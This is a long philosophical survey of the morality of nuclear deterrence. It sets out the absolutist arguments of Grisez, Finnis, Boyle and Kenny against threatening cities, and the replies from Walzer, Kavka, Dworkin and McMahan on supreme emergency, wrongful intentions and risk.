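The claim that the deterrent includes a will to kill the innocent rests on what American officials said and did. Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense, wrote in 1968 that "assured destruction is the very essence of the whole deterrence concept". Grisez's example of the threatened damage is the death of 20 million Soviet citizens, or the loss of a quarter of the population and half of the country's industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in 1982 that American retaliation must be "focused on Soviet values", which Grisez explains was a technical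 term for people and property as distinct from military forces. He counts such statements as national policy because Congress relied on them when it approved funding.

The 1987 book divides the threat into "city swapping", which means destroying an enemy city in return for one of your own, and "final retaliation", which means devastating the enemy's whole society after an all-out attack. By then officials had begun to deny that they aimed at civilians. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the American Catholic bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet population "as such". Hanink notes that within two weeks the secretary of defense told Congress that a nuclear exchange could destroy the "political, military and economic assets" that the Soviets valued most. Grisez does not think that changing targets would help, because he regards the expected civilian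 deaths as part of the threat. He adds that even the soldiers in a destroyed city would die unjustly, since the attacker would be killing them as hostages and not because they were fighting.

Johnson thinks the authors pay too little attention to smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, which in his view made the official denials more credible. This objection is serious because their argument condemns a particular deterrent on the evidence of its plans and declarations, so a state with very different plans might escape that condemnation. The authors therefore also had to address proposals to keep the weapons but remove the murderous intention.

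### Secret bluff and the chain of command

Grisez argues that a nation's deterrent policy would stay the same even if its leaders kept the missiles and the threats but privately resolved never to fire. This is because the enemy has to see a firm commitment to retaliate, and everyone who did not know the secret would still have that commitment. He admits that Reagan and a few of his advisers might have made such a decision. He thinks it would be sensible, since a country gains nothing by retaliating once deterrence has failed, and that it would be to their personal credit.

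The will to kill the innocent would exist above all in the crews, whose readiness to fire was already an objection to Ramsey's bluff. The New York Review's critic gives the example of the men on Polaris missile submarines, who cannot be bluffing even if the president is, because their job is to fire when ordered. Hanink reports that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez call deterrence a "social act", because tens of thousands of people have to prepare for the attack and many more have to support the policy politically. Only a handful of them could know it was a bluff.

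According to Kenny, deterrence requires everyone in the military chain of command to be prepared to pass on or carry out an order to massacre millions of civilians. Every serviceman he had met profoundly hoped that the order would never come. Kenny regards soldiering as an honourable and even noble profession, and finds it "very horrible" that deterrence makes a willingness to commit mass murder the mark of a good serviceman.

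The point about crews is a very strong objection to a bluff by a few leaders. A leader who bluffs may not intend to murder anyone himself, but he gets thousands of other people to form that intention.

### Possession without a threat

A state might instead keep its weapons and stop threatening to use them immorally. The weapons would still frighten an unscrupulous enemy, who would assume that nobody else had scruples either. Grisez says this suggestion might have been helpful before the United States adopted its policy. By 1982 the country had made an explicit threat, and anyone who recommended possession without the threat had to explain how the country could move to that policy. In his lecture he argues that the change would be dangerous. If the United States withdrew its threat and kept its missiles, the Soviet Union could not be sure that the new policy would last and might be tempted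 to strike while the Americans were unready to retaliate.

Grisez also considers replacing the threat with one that a state could carry out in a just war. He thinks this would require the United States to be able to fight and win a large nuclear war. He doubts it could ever acquire this ability, and believes that trying would mean an all-out arms race.

His objection to bare possession is weak by his own standards. He usually insists that bad consequences cannot settle what a country should do, yet here he rejects a possibly innocent policy because it is risky. He also expects full disarmament to end in Soviet domination, and recommends it anyway. If bare possession involved no murderous intent, its dangers would not make it wrong in the way he thinks the existing deterrent is wrong. His better reply is that the existing forces do much more than possess the weapons, because they plan, train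 and stand ready to fire them.

### Toleration and the lesser evil

In 1976 the American Catholic bishops declared it wrong even to threaten civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence. By 1982 some of them were saying that the country could tolerate its deterrent for now, as long as it worked for disarmament in the meantime. The bishops' 1983 letter accepted deterrence on a similar condition.

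Grisez answers that they misunderstood toleration. In traditional moral theology, to tolerate an evil is to permit somebody else's wrongdoing without choosing it as an end or a means. A government that protects religious liberty may tolerate false religions in this sense. Nobody can tolerate his own wrongdoing, because "an immoral will is active, not passive". Since the deterrent belongs to the American people, Grisez thinks Americans who offer to tolerate it are offering to put up with an evil they themselves are choosing.

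He also doubts that the waiting would end. The most important agreements so far, the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, had not moved either side towards giving up its deterrent. Even very successful arms control would probably leave both countries with smaller, more stable forces and the same murderous intention.

Grisez has more difficulty with Pope John Paul II, who told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. Grisez replies that the pope was speaking about deterrence in general and had not examined the American threat. He also suggests, in a rather strained reading, that people of good will could judge deterrence acceptable only until its immorality became clear to them. Finally, he says that the pope may have been wrong, since it is not clear that the pope meant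 to give a binding teaching.

Others defended deterrence as a lesser evil than Soviet domination. Grisez thinks this could mean two things. If it means that people may do something morally wrong to prevent something worse, the whole Catholic tradition forbids it. If it means that the intention to kill is not wrong, because its good effects outweigh it, Grisez denies that anyone can do the weighing. Life, freedom and justice are different kinds of good, and "there is no common scale" on which to compare life under Soviet domination with death. He says that people who claim to have weighed them "first choose and then call what they have chosen 'the lesser evil'".

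He finds support in an admission by Richard McCormick, a Jesuit who had tried harder than most theologians to defend such comparisons. McCormick wrote that "somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate", and that people "adopt a hierarchy" of values when they do. Grisez replies that a judgment is meant to guide a choice, but McCormick has people choose their ranking of values before they judge. Hanink adds that the same method can support either side. One person can argue that deterrence is the lesser evil because it protects democracy, and another that disarmament is, because a deterrent will sooner or later lead to a nuclear war that no democracy would survive.

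Grisez is persuasive about how little anyone could calculate here, but his general claim is a problem for just war theory, which requires leaders to consider whether a war's good is proportionate to its harm. He sees the problem and treats proportionality largely as a matter of fairness. On his account, leaders may not impose miseries on their own people that they would refuse to endure as ordinary citizens, or do to an enemy's people what they would not want done to theirs. A leader who uses this test must still decide how much misery a cause is worth, which seems to require some comparison of unlike goods.

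The 1987 book also contains a long attack on consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. The New York Review's critic concludes that if consequentialism is false, some acts must be wrong regardless of their results, but this does not follow. Walzer thinks it wrong to kill the innocent even when that would produce somewhat better results, but he would let a state do it to save a civilization from destruction. The critic calls this consequentialism confined to one situation, but it could equally be a strict rule with an exception for extreme cases. Johnson seems right that the real dispute with Walzer is about whether the ban on killing the innocent is absolute, and refuting consequentialism does not settle that.

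### Disarming at once

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that if the West disarmed unilaterally, it would at best have to defer to Moscow, as Finland did, and at worst share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They despised Soviet communism and believed that the West had a duty to resist it. But they held that "one can be morally barred from using the only available means" of doing one's duty. For example, we have a duty to care for people with kidney failure, but we may not take other people's kidneys to do it.

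Grisez is bleaker still in his own lecture, where he predicts that the Soviet Union would rule the United States brutally and exploit its industry. But he says people could still seek truth, friendship and holiness under Soviet rule, perhaps no less easily than in a West that the deterrent had corrupted. He rejects the slogan "better red than dead" because he thinks some people should be ready to die to prevent Soviet domination. His own slogan is "Better anything than mortal sin", since what matters to him is the difference between suffering evil and doing it.

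The practical demands fall most heavily on officials. Legislators should oppose bills that maintain the deterrent, and members of the armed forces should refuse orders to maintain it. Ordinary citizens must not support it, but the 1987 book allows them to pay their taxes and to vote for candidates who favour it, partly because they might otherwise have nobody to vote for. Hanink finds the case for allowing such votes unconvincing. Grisez thinks that withholding taxes in protest is usually a mistake, since it shifts the burden to people with less money and doesn't cut any weapons programme.

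Grisez knew that the country would probably not listen, so he also offered tentative advice on making its deterrent less immoral. Missiles that can destroy the other side's missiles give both sides a reason to strike first. He therefore suggested that the United States might do less wrong by openly aiming at cities, scrapping its land-based missiles and relying on submarines and aircraft. Ramsey had drawn the opposite conclusion from a very similar belief about killing the innocent. Grisez could accept aiming at cities because he thought the murderous intention was there whatever the target, so the main thing left to improve was stability.

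The Catholic writer George Weigel, reviewing the 1987 book in Crisis Magazine, summed up its advice as "Just say no. And surrender." He thought disarmament would have even worse consequences than the book accepted. American weapons also helped to deter a Soviet attack on China, he argued, and without them such an attack might well happen and could lead to a nuclear war that killed millions. Disarmament would also encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons. Weigel had once asked Thomas Gumbleton, a bishop who favoured unilateral disarmament, whether the risk of a Soviet-Chinese nuclear war would change his mind, and had received no answer.

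Grisez at least foresaw this. In 1982 he wrote that after American disarmament the Soviet Union would do whatever it took to dominate rivals such as China, "even including wars of terrible destruction". He still recommended disarmament. Weigel suspected that the authors would respond this way, and he had a further argument. They treat the deterrent as something the West does and the results of disarmament as something the Soviets would do. But historians partly blame Neville Chamberlain and the other appeasers of the 1930s for what Hitler did next, and Weigel asks why a government that disarmed would escape similar blame.

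An absolutist can accept some of that blame. A government that gives up its deterrent is responsible for foreseeing the consequences and for doing everything else it can to prevent them. It would still not have intended the deaths of the Chinese, and Anscombe's point about refusing to do a wicked thing applies to it. But the example shows how much the absolutist asks people to accept, because the victims of the refusal may be as innocent and numerous as the people the deterrent threatens, and they had no say in the decision.

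Weigel also doubts this account of the deterrent's intention. He argues that the deterrent's central purpose is to prevent nuclear war, and quotes the Catholic writer Michael Novak's claim that its managers "do intend to use such weapons, but only in order not to use them". This objection is weaker than Weigel hopes. The bank robber also threatens his hostage so that he will not have to shoot, and Kenny points out that people can have a good ultimate purpose and still have a bad intention about the means.

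### Kenny's version

Kenny initially belonged to the same circle, and a later edition of Stein's collection reprinted his 1962 article on counterforce strategy. In *The Logic of Deterrence* he agrees that attacking cities is murder and that the existing deterrent was unacceptable, but he argues from a weaker claim about what leaders have in mind.

Kenny concedes that leaders may not intend to retaliate. Deterrence requires only that they keep the option open. He calls this willingness and thinks it is just as wrong as the intention, since to call an act absolutely wrong is to say that it is not an option. His version of the argument is therefore easier to defend than one that requires proof of a settled intention. He tests people by asking what they would do if deterrence failed. He calls someone who says he would go through with the retaliation "a man with murder in his heart". Someone who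 says he would surrender agrees with Kenny on the fundamental question, and they can go on to discuss risks and costs.

Kenny rejects the complaint that states of mind are trivial beside the danger of war, because attitudes and plans formed in peacetime would largely decide what happened in a missile attack. Cabinets in earlier wars had time to debate and change their plans, but a president facing such an attack would have less than thirty minutes.

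Kenny also thinks that a nuclear strike can be murder even if the attacker does not intend the civilian deaths. Lackey (1986) explains in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* that Kenny borrows the legal idea that killing through reckless disregard for life can be murder. An attacker who destroys a minor military target and a large part of the surrounding population could be guilty of murder on this basis. Kenny can therefore condemn many counterforce strikes without deciding whether the attacker intended the deaths.

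Unlike Grisez, Kenny is willing to argue about risk. He imagines a defender of deterrence who says that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as communist domination, but that disarmament makes domination virtually certain while deterrence carries only a one per cent risk of war. If domination counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 for disarmament and 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, for deterrence, which makes deterrence ten times better. Kenny replies that when the stakes are so unequal and the odds so uncertain, a country should choose the policy whose worst outcome is less bad. That policy is disarmament, whose worst outcome is Soviet rule rather than nuclear devastation, because a disarmed country can always avoid a nuclear attack by surrendering.

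Lackey finds this puzzling, since the main point of deterrence is to make nuclear war less likely. He thinks Kenny should have compared the chances of war under each policy and challenged his opponents' estimates. Weigel's example of China makes the problem worse, because if Western disarmament could lead to a nuclear war elsewhere, both policies could end in nuclear devastation. Kenny's case rests on principle as well as risk, since he holds with Socrates that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. Lackey objects that Kenny never defends this principle. Kenny assumes that each person's first duty is not to become a murderer, but someone might think it more important that there be as few murders as possible.

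Grisez and Kenny differ most in practice over what to do with the weapons. Grisez wanted to dismantle the whole strategic deterrent. Kenny believed that the enemy's fear depends mostly on a country's power to destroy it and little on what its leaders declare, and he did not think that having such power was wrong in itself. Lackey reports that Kenny proposed scrapping the American land-based missiles and bombers, keeping some missile submarines to protect against nuclear blackmail, and announcing that the West would never use nuclear weapons on cities or on military targets near them. The crews would have standing orders to refuse any command to make such attacks.

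This is the kind of plan that Grisez had asked supporters of bare possession to produce, and it addresses the problem of the crews by training them to refuse to commit murder. Lackey doubted that the training would survive an international crisis or a nuclear attack. Each American submarine carried about 200 warheads and could have annihilated the Soviet population by itself. He thought that Kenny cared too much about whether the crews had the right attitude, and he preferred to put nuclear materials under the control of an international agency, so that people who wanted to use the weapons could not get them.

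## The view that a threat may be permissible though carrying it out would be wrong

Some writers agreed with Grisez and Kenny that a nuclear strike on a city would be mass murder and that no government should ever carry one out, but denied that a government must therefore give up the threat. One defense of this position is that the threat is wrong but an emergency excuses it. Another is that the wrongful intentions principle is false in some cases, so a government may form an intention it would be wrong to act on.

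### Supreme emergency

Walzer takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it early in the Second World War to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway. Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating then, but he accepts the underlying idea that a danger can be great enough to permit a state to do what the rules of war forbid. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, so neither an ordinary military defeat, however close, nor a distant catastrophe is enough.

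His main example is the British bombing of German cities. Between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942, a Nazi victory seemed close, and Walzer considers its likely consequences "immeasurably awful". Britain's bombers were its only means of attacking Germany, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, so the bombers could not reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer thinks that British leaders were right to commit a definite crime to prevent an evil without limit. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had made other ways of winning possible, and the excuse no longer applied. The raids continued until 1945 and killed roughly 300,000 Germans in all, most of them after the emergency had ended. Walzer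 does not accept the excuse for Hiroshima either, because Japan did not threaten that kind of disaster and the Americans would themselves have caused the slaughter they hoped to avert by insisting on unconditional surrender.

On Walzer's account, an emergency does not cancel anyone's rights. The people of Hamburg were as innocent in 1941 as in 1944, and leaders who override such rights take on "the burdens of criminality". Walzer can therefore call the nuclear threat immoral and still accept it.

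Walzer claims only that surrendering to a nuclear power would cost a nation values central to its independence, not that the Soviet Union was as evil as Nazi Germany. A side that obeys the rules in a conventional war can usually make up for the disadvantage in some other way, but against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons, it can do so only by threatening to reply in kind. Walzer concludes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". In his view, this emergency excuses the threat but not retaliation, which he calls "an act of pure destructiveness". He agrees with the American diplomat George Kennan, who said he would not want to retaliate against an enemy's cities.

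If the supreme emergency exception never ends, it looks very much like a repeal of the rule. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, compares supreme emergency to the old doctrine of necessity, which allowed a ruler to do whatever the survival of the state required. He thinks that doctrine is inherently open to abuse, because states readily confuse their security with their survival, and he observes that deterrence made necessity seem "near permanent". Hendrickson is a realist who accepts the doctrine, so he does not mean the comparison as a refutation, but it points to a serious problem. In 1940 the two tests excluded almost every war. When Walzer applies them to deterrence, he counts the standing possibility of an attack as imminent danger, and the loss of national independence as a horror like Nazism. He says that the enemy's ideology makes little difference, and that each new balance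 of terror between nuclear states is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. The exception therefore covers every state that has a nuclear enemy, and those are the states most likely to make nuclear threats.

Walzer replies that supreme emergency is "never a stable position". A state that relies on it must look for ways to escape and even take risks to do so, and the old rules still apply in full to conventional war. The exception is therefore temporary in principle, but it is hard to say when a government would have failed in its duty to escape. Hendrickson dates the end of the age of deterrence to about 1990. The nuclear powers kept their weapons after that, so they do not seem to have given the duty much weight.

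An absolutist would object to the exception even if it were brief. Walzer grants that a person may not attack innocent people to save his own life, yet he thinks a political community may do so to save itself. He admits he is not sure he can account for the difference, but he says it cannot be a matter of numbers, because large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. His best explanation is that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is "literally unbearable". An absolutist can agree that such a world would be horrific and that a government should do almost anything to prevent it, but object that this does not explain why the government may kill another country's children for that purpose.

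### Kavka's special deterrent situation

The other defence of the threat does not treat it as a crime. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, reprints his 1978 article and answers its critics. He defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which someone reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
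2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The possible harms are very large, and a calculation of costs and benefits strongly favours having the intention.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

In his example, a nation with a nuclear rival is confident that a sincere threat will prevent an attack, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also knows that if a surprise attack destroyed it, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might spread enough fallout and dust to end human life.

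The wrongful intentions principle implies that this nation may not form the intention to retaliate. Kavka thinks most people find the principle obvious because of how we judge intentions. If a man plans a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack before he can carry it out, we think him as bad as a murderer. We judge conditional intentions in much the same way. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a killer, even if the neighbour never insults him again.

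Kavka counters this with the principle that when enormous harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits the principle to cases in which people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent does not act, and in which acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as killing the innocent. He adds the limit on risk so that some absolutists can accept the principle. If a deterrent will very probably work, there is only a small risk that anyone will carry out the threat.

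In a special deterrent situation, these ideas lead to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate.
2. It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

Claim 1 comes from the definition of the situation, and claim 2 from the principle about disasters. Claim 3 is the wrongful intentions principle. Grisez and Kenny would reject claim 2. Kavka complains that the American bishops seemed to accept all three. He rejects claim 3, at least as a principle without exceptions.

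Kavka argues that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, so people naturally judge the two together. But some intentions have what he calls "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not anyone carries out the intention. A deterrent intention, for example, frightens the enemy as soon as the enemy learns of it. Kavka concludes that the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act should not apply when the intention's good autonomous effects outweigh the harm that carrying it out would do, after adjusting for probability.

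The philosopher David Gauthier tried to escape a parallel problem about rationality by rejecting the first claim. He argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it must also be rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Kavka answers with an example. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very sick for a day, and the money arrives in the morning, before you are due to drink. You have a very good reason to form the intention, but once you have the money you have no reason to drink. It can therefore be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out.

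### Why a good person may be unable to form the intention

In the toxin example, if you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, it is not clear how you could sincerely intend to drink it, even if you want the money. Kavka thinks that a good person in a special deterrent situation has the same problem. Such a person treats conclusive moral reasons against an act as conclusive reasons not to do it. If she is also rational, she cannot intend to do something that she believes she will have conclusive reasons not to do. Promising herself that she will retaliate would not give her any better reason to do it, so it would not give her a rational intention.

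A vengeful person who cared nothing for innocent bystanders could easily form the intention. If Kavka is correct that forming it would be right, a bad person can sometimes do the right thing when a good person cannot. This conflicts with the common belief that the right act is whatever a good person would do in the circumstances.

The good person could try to become worse, perhaps through re-education that made her keener on revenge and less concerned about innocent people. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. He concludes that morality could sometimes require a good person to corrupt herself. It could also forbid someone who is already partly corrupt to reform, if reform would remove a deterrent that prevents disaster. He suggests that the actual nuclear powers may be in this second position.

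Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since anyone justified in making the sacrifice would be preserving his integrity. Kavka replies that a right act can make the person who does it morally worse afterward.

These results help the absolutist in one respect. The intention deters because the person who has it really would kill the innocent, and Grisez had argued that such a conditional will is already complete. Kavka concedes that there is something wrong with the intention and with the character of anyone who has it, and denies only that forming it is always wrong. An absolutist can reply that forming an intention normally just means deciding, and that nobody can innocently decide to kill children if a certain event occurs. Self-corruption fits Kavka's distinction better, because the good person who begins the process has not yet decided to kill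 anyone. But she is still trying to make someone willing to commit mass murder, and if it is wrong to do that to a missile crew, it is hard to see why she may do it to herself.

The absolutist can also reject the principle about disasters. Kavka treats killing the innocent as the inherently evil act, and the intention to kill them as only creating a risk of that act. He recognises that someone who forbids the intention absolutely will reject this view, but thinks such a person pays too little attention to human happiness. His argument therefore has force against an absolutist who forbids only acts. Grisez also forbade the intention, so against him Kavka must rely mainly on the claim that the consequences are too terrible to ignore.

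### Testing the principle on other threats

Lackey defended the wrongful intentions principle with the example of a man who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets. The resolution is wrong even though he will probably never meet one and so never act on it. James Sterba, another American philosopher, used the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Kavka replies that neither the resolution nor the threat prevents a serious injustice, so neither is made in a special deterrent situation.

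Kavka therefore changes the examples. In his version of Lackey's case, your family will massacre many members of the minority if any of them approaches you, and members of the minority will stay away only if they know you intend to spit at them. In his version of Sterba's, you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. Kavka thinks the intention in the first case would be permissible and the intention in the second is no longer clearly wrong.

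The new examples may be right, but they are weak evidence about nuclear threats. No absolutist thinks that spitting at someone is wrong whatever the consequences, and the people you threaten to spit at are the people you are trying to save. The gunman threatens the thief, who is not innocent and can give the money back. A nuclear threat against a city tries to influence a government by threatening to kill people who have done nothing wrong.

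Dworkin, who thinks that both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are wrong, explains why such differences matter. He argues that if we are entitled to threaten someone with a penalty, we may be entitled to impose it even if imposing it without the threat would be wrong. Suppose a state announces that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for accident victims. The state could not otherwise take money from a drunk driver who had not hurt anyone, but the announcement makes the payment fair because he was warned, has no right to drive drunk, and can avoid paying by staying off the road. Dworkin also thinks that we may sometimes threaten people for their own protection, which would cover Kavka's version of the spitting example.

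Civilians in an enemy city cannot avoid the penalty in this way, because their government decides whether to attack. Dworkin concludes that it is wrong to bomb them because it is wrong to threaten them, and "not the other way round". This reverses the order of the wrongful intentions principle. He doubts that anyone has evidence that the American deterrent benefited Soviet citizens by making conventional war less likely. Even if it did, he thinks appealing to that benefit is reasonable only among members of the same moral community, where the people at risk have some control over those who impose the risk.

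Kavka thinks it is too strict to require a policy to benefit everyone it puts at risk. We quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that they benefit on balance, and we allow cars without showing that people who never drive are better off. This is a fair objection to a general rule about risk, but Dworkin also makes a narrower argument about risks that a state imposes on purpose, which he develops by comparing two imaginary weapons.

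The first device, which he borrows from Kavka, is the "autoretaliator", a radio device that can deflect half the incoming missiles to targets chosen in advance. Its owner chooses enemy cities. The second is a "bounce-back" shield, which sends half the incoming missiles back to their launch sites. If the enemy keeps his missiles near his cities, the two devices may put the same number of civilians at the same risk.

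Dworkin thinks that a state may use the shield but not the autoretaliator, because only the autoretaliator depends on endangering civilians. If the enemy dispersed the people of his cities, the owner of the autoretaliator would have to find a new way to endanger them, or his threat would be empty. The owner of the shield knows that his plan puts civilians in danger, but he would not need to change it if the enemy moved his missiles far from any city.

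Kavka agrees that the owners may have different values but thinks both may be acting permissibly. He compares them to someone who throws a stick of dynamite out of a window just before it explodes, although it could injure people in the street. Most people would allow this, especially if the thrower's family were in the room. But the passers-by do nothing to help the thrower escape, and he would be just as safe if the street were empty. The thrower is therefore like the owner of the shield. Kavka also notes that we accept the private family although some parents deliberately hurt their children. That violence is not the means by which families do good, so this comparison fails for the same reason.

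Dworkin's position has some awkward consequences of its own. He accepts that a state could permissibly use a shield that deflected the missiles to Switzerland, since Swiss civilians are no less innocent than the aggressor's. He leaves open whether the state could protect a city of 80,000 people by sending a missile back to a city of 8 million. Proportionality would presumably forbid that, whatever the state intended.

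### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan, writing in the same 1985 issue of the journal *Ethics* as Dworkin, calls the usual objection to deterrence the "Deontologist's Argument", after the view that some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, apart from their results. It has three premises:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state must threaten in order to deter.
2. The wrongful intentions principle is true, even for conditional intentions.
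3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence includes a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

The argument concludes that nuclear deterrence is wrong. McMahan finds the first premise plausible and accepts the third for any policy that a democracy could actually adopt, but he disputes the wrongful intentions principle.

McMahan first rejects the suggestion that such an intention is wrong because it corrupts the people who have it. On that view, the people who run the policy are its victims, and he thinks it hardly plausible to object to deterrence because it harms President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher. If the intention is a sign of corruption, that is because it is already wrong in itself. So the premise must mean that the intention is wrong in itself, and McMahan asks whether it is *absolutely* wrong.

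If the intention to carry out the threat is not absolutely prohibited, good enough consequences can justify it. A defender of deterrence can admit that the intention is an evil but argue that it is justified by the peace and freedom it secures. A critic who replies that deterrence will not bring peace is arguing about consequences and hardly needs the original argument against the intention.

McMahan thinks that if the intention is absolutely wrong, then running a deterrent that succeeds, so that nobody ever fires a missile, is as wrong as using the weapons, which he finds absurd. He reasons that the stronger a duty is, the worse it is to break and the fewer excuses there are for breaking it. Any emergency that excused a murder would also excuse a lie, for example, but many things that excuse a lie would not excuse a murder. Since nothing excuses breaking any absolute prohibition, breaking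 one must be as wrong as breaking another.

McMahan considers the absolutist's best reply, that two acts can be equally wrong without being equally evil. An absolutist who thinks murdering one person is as wrong as murdering a hundred can still say that murdering a hundred is worse and shows greater depravity. Similarly, using nuclear weapons would be far more evil than threatening to use them. McMahan accepts the distinction but does not think it saves the argument, because the deontologist's central concern is the nature of the act itself, and the number of deaths and the agent's depravity are additional considerations. The argument still implies that, in this central respect, a successful deterrent is as bad as nuclear war.

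He adds that the argument's own supporters do not seem to believe this. Nobody would recommend gradual withdrawal from a policy of actually burning cities, yet the bishops accepted deterrence for a time, and the British philosopher Barrie Paskins called it immoral but recommended only deep cuts. Paskins compared the West to a man who cannot abruptly leave a mistress who might kill herself.

Dworkin gives the absolutist a simpler answer, which is that one act can be worse than another even when both are bad enough to be forbidden. Nobody may fire a pistol at a baby, whether the pistol holds five bullets or six, but someone forced to choose between the two should choose five. This reply succeeds because whether a rule has exceptions is a different matter from how badly someone has broken it. An absolute ban on torture would not imply that a minute of torture is as wrong as a year of it. The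 reply also does not justify deterrence as the lesser evil, because a state that can disarm does not have to choose between threatening a massacre and committing one.

Supporters of the argument have been accused of not believing it. That charge is fair against the bishops and Paskins, but not against Grisez, who wanted his country to disarm at once.

### Two counterexamples

McMahan also argues that the conditional intention is the wrong thing to worry about. He imagines two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, that face the same nuclear enemy. Neither is a democracy, and in each a few people control a few weapons. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if the enemy attacks. The leaders of Incertia have heard the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided what they would do. They believe retaliation would be wrong but know they might retaliate anyway under the pressure of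 an attack.

The enemy senses Incertia's hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10 per cent chance and would retaliate half the time. Sinceria then has a 1 per cent chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 5 per cent chance. McMahan gives no figures, but his example has this structure. By the Deontologist's Argument, only Sinceria is in the wrong, though it is the less dangerous of the two.

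Kenny's version of the argument condemns both countries, because it forbids a government even to keep massacre open as an option. Incertia's leaders keep their missiles ready and have not ruled out firing them at cities. Kavka doubts that a government is innocent just because it hasn't decided. He suggests that a nation has a collective intention to retaliate if it has the weapons, has plans for using them, and would probably carry out those plans if attacked. By this test, the figures above put Incertia on the borderline. Even if Incertia has no such intention, an absolutist can condemn it for recklessness, since absolutists can accept that nuclear policies may be wrong for reasons other than wrongful intentions.

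In the other counterexample, McMahan imagines that he is the elected head of a nuclear state. His country will very probably suffer a nuclear attack unless it has a deterrent, which would make the danger negligible. He alone can release the weapons, and he knows that he never will. The people in the military chain of command believe the threat is real and are ready to obey. McMahan thinks he would have a duty to maintain the deterrent, since it would save millions of lives with no risk that anyone would fire the weapons. Yet the Deontologist's Argument implies that maintaining it is wrong, because the people in the chain of command intend to fire the weapons if ordered.

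McMahan considers the reply that the head of state is not responsible for the crews' intentions, and answers that voters could then deny responsibility for their leaders' intentions too. They could demand a deterrent and leave the guilt to the politicians who have to form the intention.

Dworkin thinks that the head of state does nothing wrong, apart from a lie that may be justified, because he is not willing to injure innocent people. He adds that the crews intend only to obey orders, as soldiers generally do. This second point is unconvincing, because soldiers who will destroy a city on command have exactly the readiness Kenny objected to. A more consistent absolutist would condemn the head of state for producing that readiness in others, as Grisez condemned a secret bluff. That is very hard to accept when millions of his own people will probably die if he refuses, so McMahan's example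 is a real difficulty for the absolutist. The example is also very artificial, because no actual government could be so certain that its weapons would never be used.

### An argument from risk

McMahan thinks the real objection to deterrence is that it risks a massacre. He therefore keeps the premise that using the weapons would be wrong and replaces the other two. His new second premise is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing wrong or to support a policy that risks wrongdoing in one's name. His third is that any deterrent citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that their government will use nuclear weapons with their authorization. It follows that, other things being equal, they should not support one.

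A person can risk an act that he would do deliberately, though this may seem an odd way to speak. McMahan gives the example of a man with a violent temper who buys a gun and so risks killing someone. A state that builds a nuclear arsenal similarly risks using it, even if it wants only to deter an attack.

This argument gives no reason to prefer Incertia to Sinceria merely because Incertia's leaders have not made up their minds. It implies that a head of state may bluff but his citizens may not support his policy, which McMahan admits is paradoxical. The argument remains deontological because it concerns what people do or authorise. Citizens must not take part in nuclear killing, but they are not required to do whatever will minimise nuclear killing by everyone.

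McMahan's principle is not absolute, since he accepts that the risk could be justified if the expected consequences of giving up deterrence were very much worse than those of keeping it. An absolutist may fairly complain that he rejected the milder version of the original argument for the same weakness. McMahan would say that his version is still a strong objection because it starts from something plainly important, the danger that a government will commit genocide in its citizens' name. That is true, but its strength then depends on how great the danger is. Kavka could accept the new principle and argue that a reliable deterrent makes the danger small enough to justify.

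Kavka is less certain that actual nuclear deterrence meets his conditions. It does so only if it does more good than harm, no other defence would work, and it requires an intention to retaliate immorally. He considers a policy of "Scrupulous Retaliation", under which a state would intend only limited strikes on military and economic targets far from cities. He worries that this policy would be too weak to deter a reckless future leader, and that a war it failed to prevent might kill more enemy civilians than a harsher threat would have put at risk. If the state announced the policy, the enemy could move its most valuable assets into cities, while keeping the policy secret would raise the same objection as a secret bluff.

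Kavka concludes that nobody knows whether a state could deter reliably without an immoral intention, but he does not think his defence has to settle this. If a state can deter reliably without one, it can keep a deterrent without violating the wrongful intentions principle. If it cannot, and the benefits of deterrence are great enough, his exception to the principle applies. An absolutist would accept the first of these claims but reject the exception, since he denies that any benefit is great enough to permit the intention. He could accept a deterrent only if the strikes it threatened did not involve intentionally killing civilians.

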